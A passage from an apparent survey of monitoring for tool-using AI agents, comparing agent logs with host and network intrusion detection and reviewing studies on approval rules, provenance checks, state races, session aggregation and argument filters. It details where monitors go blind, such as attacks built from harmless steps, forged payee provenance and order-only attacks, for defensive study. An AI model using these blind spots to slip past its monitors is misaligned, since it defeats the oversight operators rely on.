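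The combined method got all six runs right, but six runs chosen by its designers are very little evidence. The designers replayed recorded sessions, supplied a suitable policy for each one and told the agent whether the configuration file contained a key. In everyday use, working out the right policy may be the hardest part. Like AgentSight's case studies, the test gives no useful estimate of how many attacks the method would miss or how often it would block legitimate work.

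The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Many MCP tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections. Developers have to add the sandboxes themselves. For a remote tool, the client also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code, which would require special hardware support.

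The analysis can't follow a tool's requests into a shell command, a database or an online service. Rules based on domains are a crude substitute, since reading a post on a social media site and publishing one may involve the same domain. Blocking a call can also leave a job partly finished. If an agent writes a file, processes it and then attempts a third step that breaks the policy, the first two effects remain because the prototype can't undo them as a group.

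## Approvals, timing and surrounding state

A monitor may be unable to tell whether the agent should have emailed Priya, even with a complete record of her address, the text, the attached sales report and every change the email tool made. If the company publishes its results on Friday, sending the report on Thursday could be a leak, while sending it the following Monday is routine. The email might need the finance director's approval. Priya might have left the company the day before. The agent might have found her address in the staff directory, or on a web page that an attacker wrote.

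The same call can be right or wrong depending on who approved it, when the agent made it, where its values came from and what state the company's systems were in. If the record leaves out these facts, a monitor misses attacks made up of ordinary actions in the wrong circumstances, including attacks that build up over several calls that are each harmless on their own.

### The place in a program that makes the call

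Monitors of ordinary programs had a similar problem. Mutz and colleagues' 2006 argument models grouped the files a program opens at startup with those it opens later, so a value that was normal at one stage looked normal at every stage.

A year later, Mutz, Robertson and colleagues added the place in the program that each system call came from (*Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*). With every call, their monitor records the call stack, which is the program's in-memory list of running functions, each started by the one before. The monitor keeps separate argument models for each combination of call and stack. If a combination never occurred in training, it raises an alarm whatever the arguments are.

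Separate models help only if different places in a program use different values. To check this, the team counted the distinct pairs of value and place for each system call. If $A$ is the actual number of pairs, $O$ the lowest number possible and $W$ the highest, the score is

$$Q = \frac{A-O}{W-O}.$$

In their example, one place in a program opens `/tmp/a`, `/tmp/b` and `/tmp/c`, while two other places open only `/tmp/a`. That makes five pairs of place and file. The minimum possible is three and the maximum is nine, so $Q$ is (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or one third. On nine real programs, the average was 0.063 and the highest was 0.169, so most values belonged to one place or very few.

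The main test used 64 days of data from ten computers in a student laboratory. The team trained the models on the first 39 days, set alarm thresholds on the next seven and looked for false alarms in the last 18. The false alarm rate fell from 2.89 to 1.09 per 10,000 system calls.

| Programs | System calls | False alarms without the stack | False alarms with the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cfexecd`, `cupsd` and `idmapd` | 0.8 million | 9,311 | 1,296 |
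| The other six | 44.0 million | 3,645 | 3,564 |
| All nine | 44.8 million | 12,956 | 4,860 |

Almost all of the improvement came from three programs that made less than 2% of the calls. For `sshd`, which handles remote logins, false alarms rose from 1,931 to 2,084. Of these, 652 occurred because someone logged in who hadn't logged in during training. With the stack, the ten machines together still produced about 270 false alarms a day.

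Mutz and colleagues also tried three attacks, all of which the monitor missed without the call stack and caught with it. One attack targeted a program for handing in homework, which normally starts other programs to pack up a student's files. The attack made it start one more, and this looked normal until the monitor could tell which part of the code had started it. In a second attack on the same program, the attacker changed the name and time in the log of submissions without disturbing the order of system calls. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show what a model without the stack can miss.

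An AI agent has no close equivalent of the call stack, because the same loop makes every tool call. The nearest thing is probably the agent's current step in the task, which a default tool record doesn't contain.

### Settings that rule out part of a program

A program's settings also affect which calls are normal. In *Environment-sensitive intrusion detection*, Giffin, Dagon and colleagues (2005) built a monitor that takes these settings into account. One of their examples is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Versions before 3.0.2 had a flaw in code that a legitimate run could reach only when a setting called `uselogin` was on.

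Earlier monitors built from a program's code accepted those calls anyway, because they had to allow for every possible configuration. If $L_e$ is the set of call sequences that the program can produce with settings $e$, and $E$ is the set of all possible settings, these monitors accepted

$$L_s = \bigcup_{e \in E} L_e.$$

The new monitor reads the configuration files, command-line options and environment variables when a program starts. It then removes the parts of its model that the current settings rule out and fills in values that depend on those settings. For example, if the settings name a folder for temporary files, the model can restrict some deletions to that folder.

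The full paper, in the conference volume *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (Valdes and Zamboni, 2006), tests the method on four programs. It measures the average number of potentially dangerous system calls that the model would accept next, so lower is better. A more thorough analysis of arguments reduced this number by 61–100%, depending on the program. Adding the settings raised the reduction to 76–100%. The monitor added about half a second to two short-running programs and 2.8% to a run of about a minute.

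These figures measure how much behaviour the models permit, not how many attacks they catch. Giffin and colleagues showed that an attack can imitate behaviour that would be normal under different settings. A monitor can detect this if it has the program's actual settings. They had to work out by hand how each program depended on its settings, finding between 10 and 24 dependencies per program.

Their monitor can read the settings once because it uses only settings that stay fixed for the whole run. But an office agent's circumstances change as it works. For example, somebody might approve a payment, a customer might cancel an order, or a colleague might edit the file the agent is about to send.

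### Five rules about earlier approval

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested how far existing records of agents support rules about circumstances such as prior approval. The paper sets out five general rules, called obligations. Each requires an approval, consent or confirmation during the run before the agent takes a certain type of risky action.

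| Rule | Type of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Irreversible or destructive | Delete, cancel |
| O2 | Removing a protection | Disable, unlock |
| O3 | Committing money | Transfer, pay |
| O4 | Sending data out | Send, share, upload |
| O5 | Operating or configuring something | Adjust a device, execute |

They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order, timing and data of events. The first rule is

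$$\Box\,\forall a.\ \bigl(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\bigr).$$

The square means "at every point in the run", and the black diamond means "at some point up to now". In words, whenever the agent takes a destructive action $a$, an approval for $a$ must already have occurred.

The team replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks rules of this kind, and did not run any agents. Some were runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that Ray also used. The others came from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless calls leads to a final harmful one.

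MonPoly reads events, so software must first convert each tool call into one. The table shows this conversion for run 395 in STAC.

| Tool call | Event that MonPoly receives |
|---|---|
| `search_db` | – |
| `read` | – |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | `approval(395)` |
| `delete` | `destructive(395)` |

The events record the type of action and the run number. They leave out what the agent searched for and read, which item the confirmation covered, and which item the agent deleted. MonPoly raises no alarm because an approval comes before the deletion, but every run in STAC is an attack, so MonPoly has missed one. The approval is also only a call to a tool with "confirm" in its name, and the event doesn't show that a person agreed to anything.

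The five rules flagged the harmful final call in 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo, they flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls.

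The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a third collection, where they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of R-Judge's unsafe records involve harmful text, such as false information or bad advice, which rules about types of action can't detect.

Attacks built from harmless steps also leave a monitor little time to respond. On STAC, a rule fired before the final harmful call in only 11.8% of attacks, and at that call in another 61.5%. On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, typically one call earlier. Some of those early alarms may have concerned a harmless part of the user's own task.

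### Rules that end up checking only the type of action

The AgentDojo result can't show whether checking approvals helps, because none of the runs contains one. An action breaks the first rule when

$$\text{destructive}(a) \wedge \neg\,\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a).$$

If the record never contains an approval, a rule that flags destructive actions taken without approval will flag every destructive action. A list of keywords such as "delete" and "transfer" would flag the same actions.

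The results therefore depend heavily on what the agent's normal job involves.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

A banking agent moves money whether or not anyone has attacked it, so the rules flag nearly everything it does. Travel tasks involve few payments or outgoing messages, so the rules flag little and miss most attacks. A company that looked only at detection rates would choose these rules for its banking agent, where they would be close to useless because they flag normal activity as well as attacks.

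Converting actions into events can also record approvals that never happened. In the first version of the test, the software treated any tool name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. "Slack" contains "ack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and kept the rules from firing for the rest of the run. After the team corrected this, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

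Sorting tools by name remains a source of error. When the team tried other ways of assigning tools to the five types, the AgentDojo detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged from 26.0% to 43.9%. The assignments that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms.

### Where a payee or recipient came from

AgentDojo's records contain some useful history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier who appears in the account's past transactions. In the attacked run, the recipient's account number appears only in the text of an email. Like Ray's pairs of calls, the two runs differ in where something came from, but here an earlier tool result can reveal the difference.

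They therefore replaced the general rule about money with one about the payee $p$:

$$\Box\,\forall p.\ \bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known\_payee}(p)\bigr).$$

A payee counts as known if it appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in the account's data. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared in a structured field, such as a contact or a meeting participant. The table compares each new rule with the general rule it replaces.

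| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any unapproved email or other export | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule removes nearly half of the false alarms and loses about an eighth of the detections. That is probably worthwhile for a bank, although a false-alarm rate of 24% is still far too high for a monitor that blocks payments. The harmless samples are also small, with 25 banking runs and 46 office runs.

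When the team combined runs from all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the general rule had flagged. The recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs. Neither rule could flag a harmless run that the general rule had passed, because each flags only some of the cases that the general rule flags. The new rules also lost few detections, which is a more informative result.

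Kekatos and colleagues also found that an attacker could forge the provenance these rules relied on. Accepting a value only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made stopped the forgeries they tested, without changing the detection or false alarm rates.

A payee rule would also have a weakness, because every new supplier is unknown at first. Someone has to confirm the first payment, and the monitor needs a record of that confirmation.

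### What existing test data leave out

The team tested what each field contributes by removing fields from the AgentDojo banking records and putting them back in stages. If the records give only the type of action, a monitor can flag transfers in general. Adding the payee makes the better rule possible. Adding a trustworthy source for the payee's details doesn't change the scores on the original runs. It helps only when an attacker tries to forge those details, so a test without such an attacker would not show its value.

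The next two stages were to add approvals, then times and system state. The team couldn't test either stage, because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval or a timestamp.

They then checked all three collections for the facts that rules about circumstances need. The percentages are shares of runs or records.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
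| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock time | None | None | None |
| System state as structured data | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

Approvals are missing from the records partly because users gave few of them. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and so can't approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages. A strict search of those messages found permission in 39 of the 483 runs, but it came before the harmful step in only three.

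τ-bench, by contrast, is a set of customer service tasks whose rules tell the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Users send about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gave explicit permission before the change. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks an approval rule would catch. None of the four collections has both approvals and attacks in useful numbers.

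### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum set of twelve fields for future test data. The table lists them with plausible values for Priya's email.

| Field | Priya's email |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 10:42:07 on Monday |
| `actor` | Office agent |
| `tool` | `send_email` |
| `action` | Send |
| `object` | `/reports/q3_sales.pdf` |
| `recipient` | `priya@example.com` |
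| `source` | Staff directory |
| `approval_id` | The finance director's approval, number 212 |
| `session_id` | The employee's request, number 88 |
| `state_before` | Report published, not yet sent to Priya |
| `state_after` | Report published, sent to Priya |
| `trust_domain` | Internal |

With these fields, a monitor could distinguish most of the cases at the start of this section. If the agent had sent the report too early, without approval, or to an address from a web page, at least one field would differ. The existing collections include the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient.

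The team argues that recording all twelve takes little work, because the test software has the information when it calls a tool. It may take more work outside a test. A live monitor might have to query several systems to fill in `state_before`, and a monitor that blocks calls has to decide before `state_after` exists.

The schema also has no field for the text of a message or the amount of a payment. An approval for 100 euros could look the same as one for 10,000, unless the approval number leads to a fuller record. The team recommends tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, but couldn't test this with its data.

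### How old an approval is and which task it covers

A real approval can expire before the agent acts on it. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an agent to export data only if somebody consented less than 24 hours earlier. In their example, somebody consents at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes, but the same export at hour 48 breaks the rule. After a new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes.

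They made up these logs because none of the collections has clock times. The example shows that the logic can express a time limit, but it doesn't test whether the limit would catch attacks. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, has a similar gap. It records each call's tool, arguments, result and position in the run, so a monitor can check that an agent searched before it answered, but not how much time passed in between.

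Some monitors measure recency in events instead of hours. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that responds to computer failures. Before making a repair, the agent needs an approval within the last six events and a saved copy of the system within the last three. When the log leaves out routine diagnostic steps, approvals can look more recent than they are. If three steps after an approval were missing, an approval from eight events ago would look five events old, and the monitor would wrongly accept it.

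An approval may also have been given for another task. In a second test, Ferrando required approval for each incident before the agent could send a report about it. The test had six unsafe requests and two safe ones, and the monitor received three versions of the record.

| Record | Unsafe reports sent | Safe reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, with the incident | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
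| Approvals and reports, without the incident | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Reports only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

When the log omitted which incident an approval was for, approval for incident A looked like approval for incident B, so one unapproved report went out. When the log covered only calls made through MCP, it contained the reports but not the approvals, which the agent's own software handled. The system then blocked both legitimate reports.

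A monitor needs to see an action's content as well as its circumstances. Ferrando also ran 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, past two monitors. One had the history of approvals and saved copies but not the reports' text or destination, while the other had the text and destination but no history. Each let two unsafe requests through on its own, but together they stopped all six without blocking a safe one. The requests were constructed to include both kinds of problem, so the counts show that the two records complement each other but not how often either problem occurs.

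### State that changes after the check

A tool call can have valid arguments and still be wrong because of the current state of an account. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up an airline reservation and later cancels it, although the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The reservation number is correct, so the monitor can find the mistake only by comparing the call with the reservation itself.

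LedgerAgent keeps the results of successful lookups in a separate ledger. Just before a call that would change something, it checks the call against rules written for the particular business. One rule, for example, allows a return only if the order has arrived. The ledger does not record a change as successful just because the agent made the call, so the agent has to look up the new state.

A ledger can still go out of date if somebody else makes a change. Uddin and colleagues tested three models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and only the telecom tasks let the customer, as well as the agent, change the shared state. The table shows the average share of tasks completed in a single attempt.

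| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% to 74.0% | 57.5% to 70.6% | 90.8% to 76.5% |
| GLM-5 | 66.5% to 76.0% | 61.0% to 67.1% | 80.3% to 75.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% to 63.0% | 33.6% to 58.1% | 81.8% to 74.8% |

With the ledger, every model improved on the airline and retail tasks and got worse on the telecom tasks. Outdated ledger entries are one possible reason for the decline, though the telecom tasks differ in other ways too. Even so, two of the three models became more consistent on the telecom tasks, completing more of them in all four attempts.

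A monitor checks the state before the tool acts, and the state can change in between. Suppose two agents share a budget of 1,000 euros, and each asks to spend 800. If the monitor checks both requests before either payment goes through, it finds enough money both times and allows both. The agents then overspend the budget by 600 euros, even though each record is accurate.

Mutz and colleagues describe a version of this race inside a single program. The program checks a file name, but the name changes before the program opens the file. The names and order of the system calls stay the same, as in other attacks on security-critical data.

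Ferrando proves that a monitor can prevent every unsafe effect only if every action passes through it, it rejects every unsafe action, and the software carries out the rejection. The check must also use the state that exists when the action takes place. The software can ensure this by handling requests one at a time or, if several run at once, by checking and releasing each action in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Putting the log in the right order afterwards doesn't ensure that the check used the right state.

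The record needs to separate attempts from completed actions. If the monitor blocks an 800-euro payment but counts it as spent, it will wrongly reject the next valid request. If it deletes the attempt from the log, an investigator loses evidence that something tried to make the payment. The budget check and the payment also happen at different times, so a record with a single timestamp can't show whether the budget still held 1,000 euros when a payment went through.

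## Whole sessions reduced to counts and totals

Some monitors receive only one row for a whole session, with entries such as the number of tool calls, the total time and the amount of text sent. This is called aggregation, and it removes facts that even a minimal log of individual calls contains, such as which call came first.

Aggregation is a standard step in intrusion detection. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) explains that software takes a unit of data chosen in advance, such as all the system calls of one process, and turns it into a list of attributes called a feature vector. The detector then evaluates the vector. A short vector has advantages, because every extra feature needs more computing time and training data, and a poor feature adds noise.

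### Two sessions with the same totals

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to correct one digit in the sales report and email the report to Priya. The agent could make the same three calls in either of two orders.

| Step | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file` | `read_file` |
| 2 | `edit_file` | `send_email` |
| 3 | `send_email` | `edit_file` |

Priya gets the corrected report in session A and the old one in session B. Changing one digit doesn't change the file's length, so if each call takes equally long in both sessions, both sessions produce the same row: three calls, three different tools, one email, no errors, and the same total time and size.

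The number of orders that share a row grows quickly. If a session has $n$ calls, of which $n_1$ use the first tool, $n_2$ the second and so on up to $n_k$, the number of possible orders is

$$\frac{n!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_k!}.$$

A session with four searches, three file reads, two edits and one email could have happened in 12,600 orders.

Totals also omit the links between events. Suppose the agent has to send the sales report to Priya and the payroll file to the payroll manager, but mixes up the attachments. The number of emails, the recipients, the files, the total size and the order of the tool calls are all still correct.

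Attacks that leave totals unchanged cause harm through the order of events or the links between them. A monitor that receives one row per session can't detect these attacks, and it can't check rules about order, such as Kekatos and colleagues' requirement that an approval come before a deletion. It can still detect an agent that sends four hundred emails in an hour.

### Network flow records

A network flow is a series of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. Wu et al. (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, use CICFlowMeter, a program that groups packets travelling in both directions into flows and calculates 80 statistics for each flow, including its duration, the number of packets and the gaps between them. Wu et al. call this feature set the de facto standard in research on flow-based detection.

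For Priya's email, the flow record would contain the addresses of the agent's computer and the mail server and the size and timing of the traffic, but not the message. If the email tool sent several messages over one connection, the record would combine them. It also wouldn't link the email to an earlier connection over which the agent had downloaded the attachment.

Operators often summarise flows again, as totals for each time period. *Auditing Inferential Blind Spots* (2026) proposes checking, while designing a network's monitoring, which suspicions an investigator could no longer support after each round of summarising.

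Flow records are well suited to detecting attacks that flood a target with traffic from many machines, because the signs of such an attack are spread across the traffic as a whole and may not be visible on any single computer (Wu et al.). A monitor can also count and time packets whose contents it can't read. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) notes that rules that look for known patterns in packet contents fail completely on encrypted traffic. But it adds that a monitor using flow statistics has to wait for the flow to end, and that CICFlowMeter analyses some application data. Detectors that supposedly don't inspect content may therefore depend on it.

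Most studies of machine learning for network intrusion detection use flow data, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). High scores on such data may be a poor guide to performance on a working network. Apruzzese observes in *SoK* (2026), a review of network intrusion detection research, that some evaluations involve no experiment on any network, even a synthetic one. Security staff also work from high-level reports, not from individual samples flagged by a classifier. A score for sorting flow records into harmful and harmless therefore doesn't show how many attacks the staff would notice.

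Zavrak compares flow records with tool-call metadata, but argues that metadata is less useful for agents because attacks on tool calls mainly change the content of the calls.

### Counts of system calls

In *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection*, Yoon, Mohan and colleagues (2015) count how often a program makes each type of system call during one run. The record omits the order of the calls, their arguments and which calls belonged together.

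The method was designed for embedded systems, the small computers built into other devices. Every second, the test program takes a picture, compresses it, uploads it and logs what it did, much as a surveillance drone might. In about half of the runs, it skips the upload.

The monitor first sorts 2,000 normal runs into groups with similar counts. It found five groups, which differed in whether the program uploaded the picture and how large the picture was. For a new run with counts $\mathbf{x}$, the monitor calculates the distance to each group,

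$$d = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ contains the group's average counts and $\Sigma$ describes how the counts vary, separately and together. If only one count varies, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. In the group with small pictures and no upload, the program made 17.4 `write` calls on average, with a standard deviation of 1.25. A run with 12 such calls is 4.3 standard deviations away. The cutoff was 1.96, so the monitor would flag the run unless it was close to another group.

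Yoon and colleagues ran each attack 300 times and compared the counts with a monitor that learns short sequences of calls. The table shows the share of attacks each method caught, with sequence patterns limited to three or five calls.

| Effect of the attack | Counts | Sequences, limit 3 | Sequences, limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login details sent to an outsider | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picture sent to an outsider after the normal upload | 100% | 0% | 100% |
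| Picture sent to an outsider in a run with no normal upload | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Picture replaced with a black image | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Command shell started | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Counts did better than the shorter sequences because they cover the whole run. A second upload can look normal over a few calls, but it gives the run too many network calls. A black image compresses to a smaller file, so the program makes fewer `write` calls than usual. The sequence method had less trouble with the longer limit, so these results favour counts over short sequences, not over all methods that use order. In Mutz and colleagues' comparison on the 1999 data, a method that ignored order also missed no more attacks than one that used it.

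Both methods failed when the stolen picture was the only upload in the run, since a legitimate run makes the same calls in the same order. Telling these runs apart requires knowing the upload's destination, which is an argument to the upload call.

None of the attacks only rearranged a normal set of calls, so the test doesn't measure how badly counts perform on attacks that leave totals unchanged. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss small changes in order and recommend using it alongside a sequence method.

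The monitor wrongly flagged 35 of 2,000 new harmless runs (1.75%). A looser cutoff reduced this to 17 (0.85%) without missing any more attacks. Even at the lower rate, a program that runs once a second would still set off about 30 false alarms an hour.

Checking a run against the five groups took about five millionths of a second on an ordinary processor. The time depends on how many types of call the monitor counts, not on how many calls the program makes. That makes counting attractive for a small device, but the monitor can't check a run until it is over.

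### Session features from agent traces

Zavrak cites two studies of agent traces in OpenTelemetry's format. One reports up to 98% accuracy and the other reports a false alarm rate of 66.7%, but the studies had different aims and used very different records.

The 98% comes from *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which looked for failures that don't necessarily produce an error message, rather than attacks. Its main test used a group of agents that answer questions about the stock market. A run counted as abnormal if it contained an error, departed from the path that experts expected ("drift"), or called any agent or tool more than once (a "cycle").

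The study described each run with 16 features, including the number of tool calls, the number of different steps, the total time and the amount of text the models processed. The features also covered the path the run took and the text of its prompts, so the study can't show how well totals would work alone.

XGBoost classified 98.0% of the stock market runs correctly and found 97.0% of the abnormal ones. Calling every run abnormal would have been right about 62% of the time. A method that learned only from normal runs reached 96.5% accuracy, which matters to operators with few labelled failures. On a second group of agents, which did research and writing, XGBoost scored 94.8% and the other method scored 89.6%.

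The definition of a cycle made part of the task easy, because a monitor can detect a repeated tool by counting. A run with more tool calls than distinct tools must have repeated one. The most influential features were counts of tools, agents and steps. The definition would also label an office agent abnormal for sending two emails the user had asked for.

The random split may also have helped the detector. The stock market data combine 525 user prompts with three sets of instructions and three language models, which makes 4,725 runs. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its counts of normal and abnormal runs add up to 4,725.) Pathak and colleagues don't say that they kept runs of the same prompt together, so the detector may have trained on other runs of the same prompts it was tested on. Zavrak found that this kind of overlap can make metadata look much better than it is.

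XGBoost missed 13 of 438 abnormal runs, and the other method missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to be short ones that had drifted from the expected path without repeating a call or causing an error, so their features looked normal. Pathak and colleagues also list answers that leave out requested information as a silent failure, but didn't label runs for it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that such omissions are hard to find because they barely change the shape of a run.

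*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) reports the false alarm rate of 66.7% for a detector meant to catch attacks made up of steps that look harmless on their own. The detector was a language model with 8 billion parameters that Del Rosario had trained further on security examples, although Zavrak's table of earlier work lists it as a tree-based method. It read the text of each trace, with the actions in order, so aggregation can't explain its false alarms.

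The test had only 30 traces, and the model could call each one benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Verdict | Attacks | Harmless traces |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 10 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 5 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 |

The table follows Del Rosario's description of the results, although the paper's own summary table counts the six suspicious attacks as benign. Most of the traces the model called malicious were harmless. One false alarm was for an agent that queried a database, turned the results into a PDF and emailed it, which is much like the office agent's normal work.

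Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and giving it examples, didn't change the scores. Recording events in order is of little use if the monitor hasn't learned what normal work looks like. With 15 harmless traces, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%, but even 40% would be far too high for everyday use.

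### How TraceAegis keeps order and links

TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' detector, learns from normal runs which tools have to come before others. In the clinic example, the agent always looks up the symptoms, then analyses the patient's description, then contacts one or more departments, so TraceAegis places these tools on three levels. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent can contact them in either order, so both are on the third level.

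The detector then splits each run into smaller units. A run that contacts two departments becomes two units, each with the two early steps and one department. A language model summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis applies its two checks, on order and on meaning, to these units instead of to whole runs. This discards some of the order, but only where past runs suggest that it doesn't matter.

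Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. It detected 132 of 140 runs (94.3%) in which a test team had disturbed the normal path. In one example, the agent wrote its report before checking the software's behaviour instead of after. It took the same five steps as usual, so a count of calls would look normal, although the report's length or the timing might have changed.

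To see what each part contributes, the team removed the levels or the conditions and repeated the clinic test with two language models. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without levels | 0.499 | 0.756 |
| Without conditions | 0.892 | 0.908 |

Removing the levels did the most damage, but this doesn't show how much order alone matters. Without the levels, the language model had to summarise whole runs at once, and it produced muddled rules, including one that mixed up visits to three different departments.

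The scores for the complete version of TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless clinic runs. At that rate, an office with 980 harmless sessions a day would get about 33 false alarms. TraceAegis also needs the inputs and outputs of every tool call, so it can't work from a row of totals.

TraceAegis could catch the email that went out before the correction if the agent had always edited reports before sending them. But if some normal jobs involved sending a file first and editing it later, TraceAegis might learn that the two steps can happen in either order and fail to flag the uncorrected report.

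## Ways to put information back, and their costs

A monitor can tell Priya's email from the payroll email only if the log includes more than the tool's name and the outcome. Many research systems already record more. In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 methods of logging agents in detail. These methods commonly record the inputs, results, timing and costs of the agent's operations. Fewer record the agent's reasons for an action or the permissions behind it. Software can copy an argument directly from a call, but it can record a permission only if something exposes the permission and links it to that call. Few methods combine the agent's own context with outside observation such as kernel-level tracing.

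When a log doesn't record an agent's reasons for its actions, software that analyzes the log later has to guess them. Watson, one system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be plausible, but it isn't something the agent wrote.

Companies with several logging systems often convert all their records to one format. Each source needs its own conversion rules, and records that look the same after conversion can still mean different things. For example, one agent's `delete` might move a file to a recycle bin while another's erases it permanently. If both are recorded as "delete", a rule that flags irreversible actions will misclassify one of them.

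Keeping the raw event beside the converted one lets people find such a mistake, correct the rule and convert the old records again. Kekatos and colleagues could fix the error that turned "Slack" into an approval because they still had the original tool names. FOAP, another system in the survey, keeps both versions and uses a language model to help convert events. In its tests, conversion failed more often as events became more varied and took longer as they became more complex. Raw events also take up space, and they don't include anything the logging software didn't capture.

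### Checking the text of arguments before a call runs

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that reads the arguments of each tool call and decides whether the call may run. It intercepts the model's request, pauses the agent and checks the call in three stages.

In the first stage, Aegis collects all text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to collect, it treats the call as suspicious. The second stage compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as the names of sensitive files or commands hidden in a database query. Aegis gives more weight to the contents of the arguments than to the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name doesn't by itself clear a dangerous call. The third stage applies the operator's own rules about the form and values of the arguments. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for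 a person, who sees the full arguments.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the team's test. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries that used "OR" to combine conditions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a language model usually takes.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well Aegis detects unfamiliar attacks. The team took the 48 cases from published techniques, which are the kind of attack the patterns describe, and acknowledges that Aegis may miss new variants. The false alarm rate is more informative, although it would vary by office. At a rate of 1.2%, an agent that sends 980 harmless emails would set off about 12 false alarms.

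The payroll email would be hard to catch with the built-in patterns, because no text in its arguments is dangerous in itself. One pattern detects personal information, including email addresses, but it would match Priya's address as well as the stranger's. An operator could add a policy that allows emails only to the company's own domain. This would stop the payroll email, but it would also block every legitimate email to a customer.

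### Rules taken from a written manual

Many companies already have staff manuals with rules about who may do what. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns such a manual into rules that software can check before every tool call.

Their main example is a manual for booking business travel. It requires staff to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the first rule becomes

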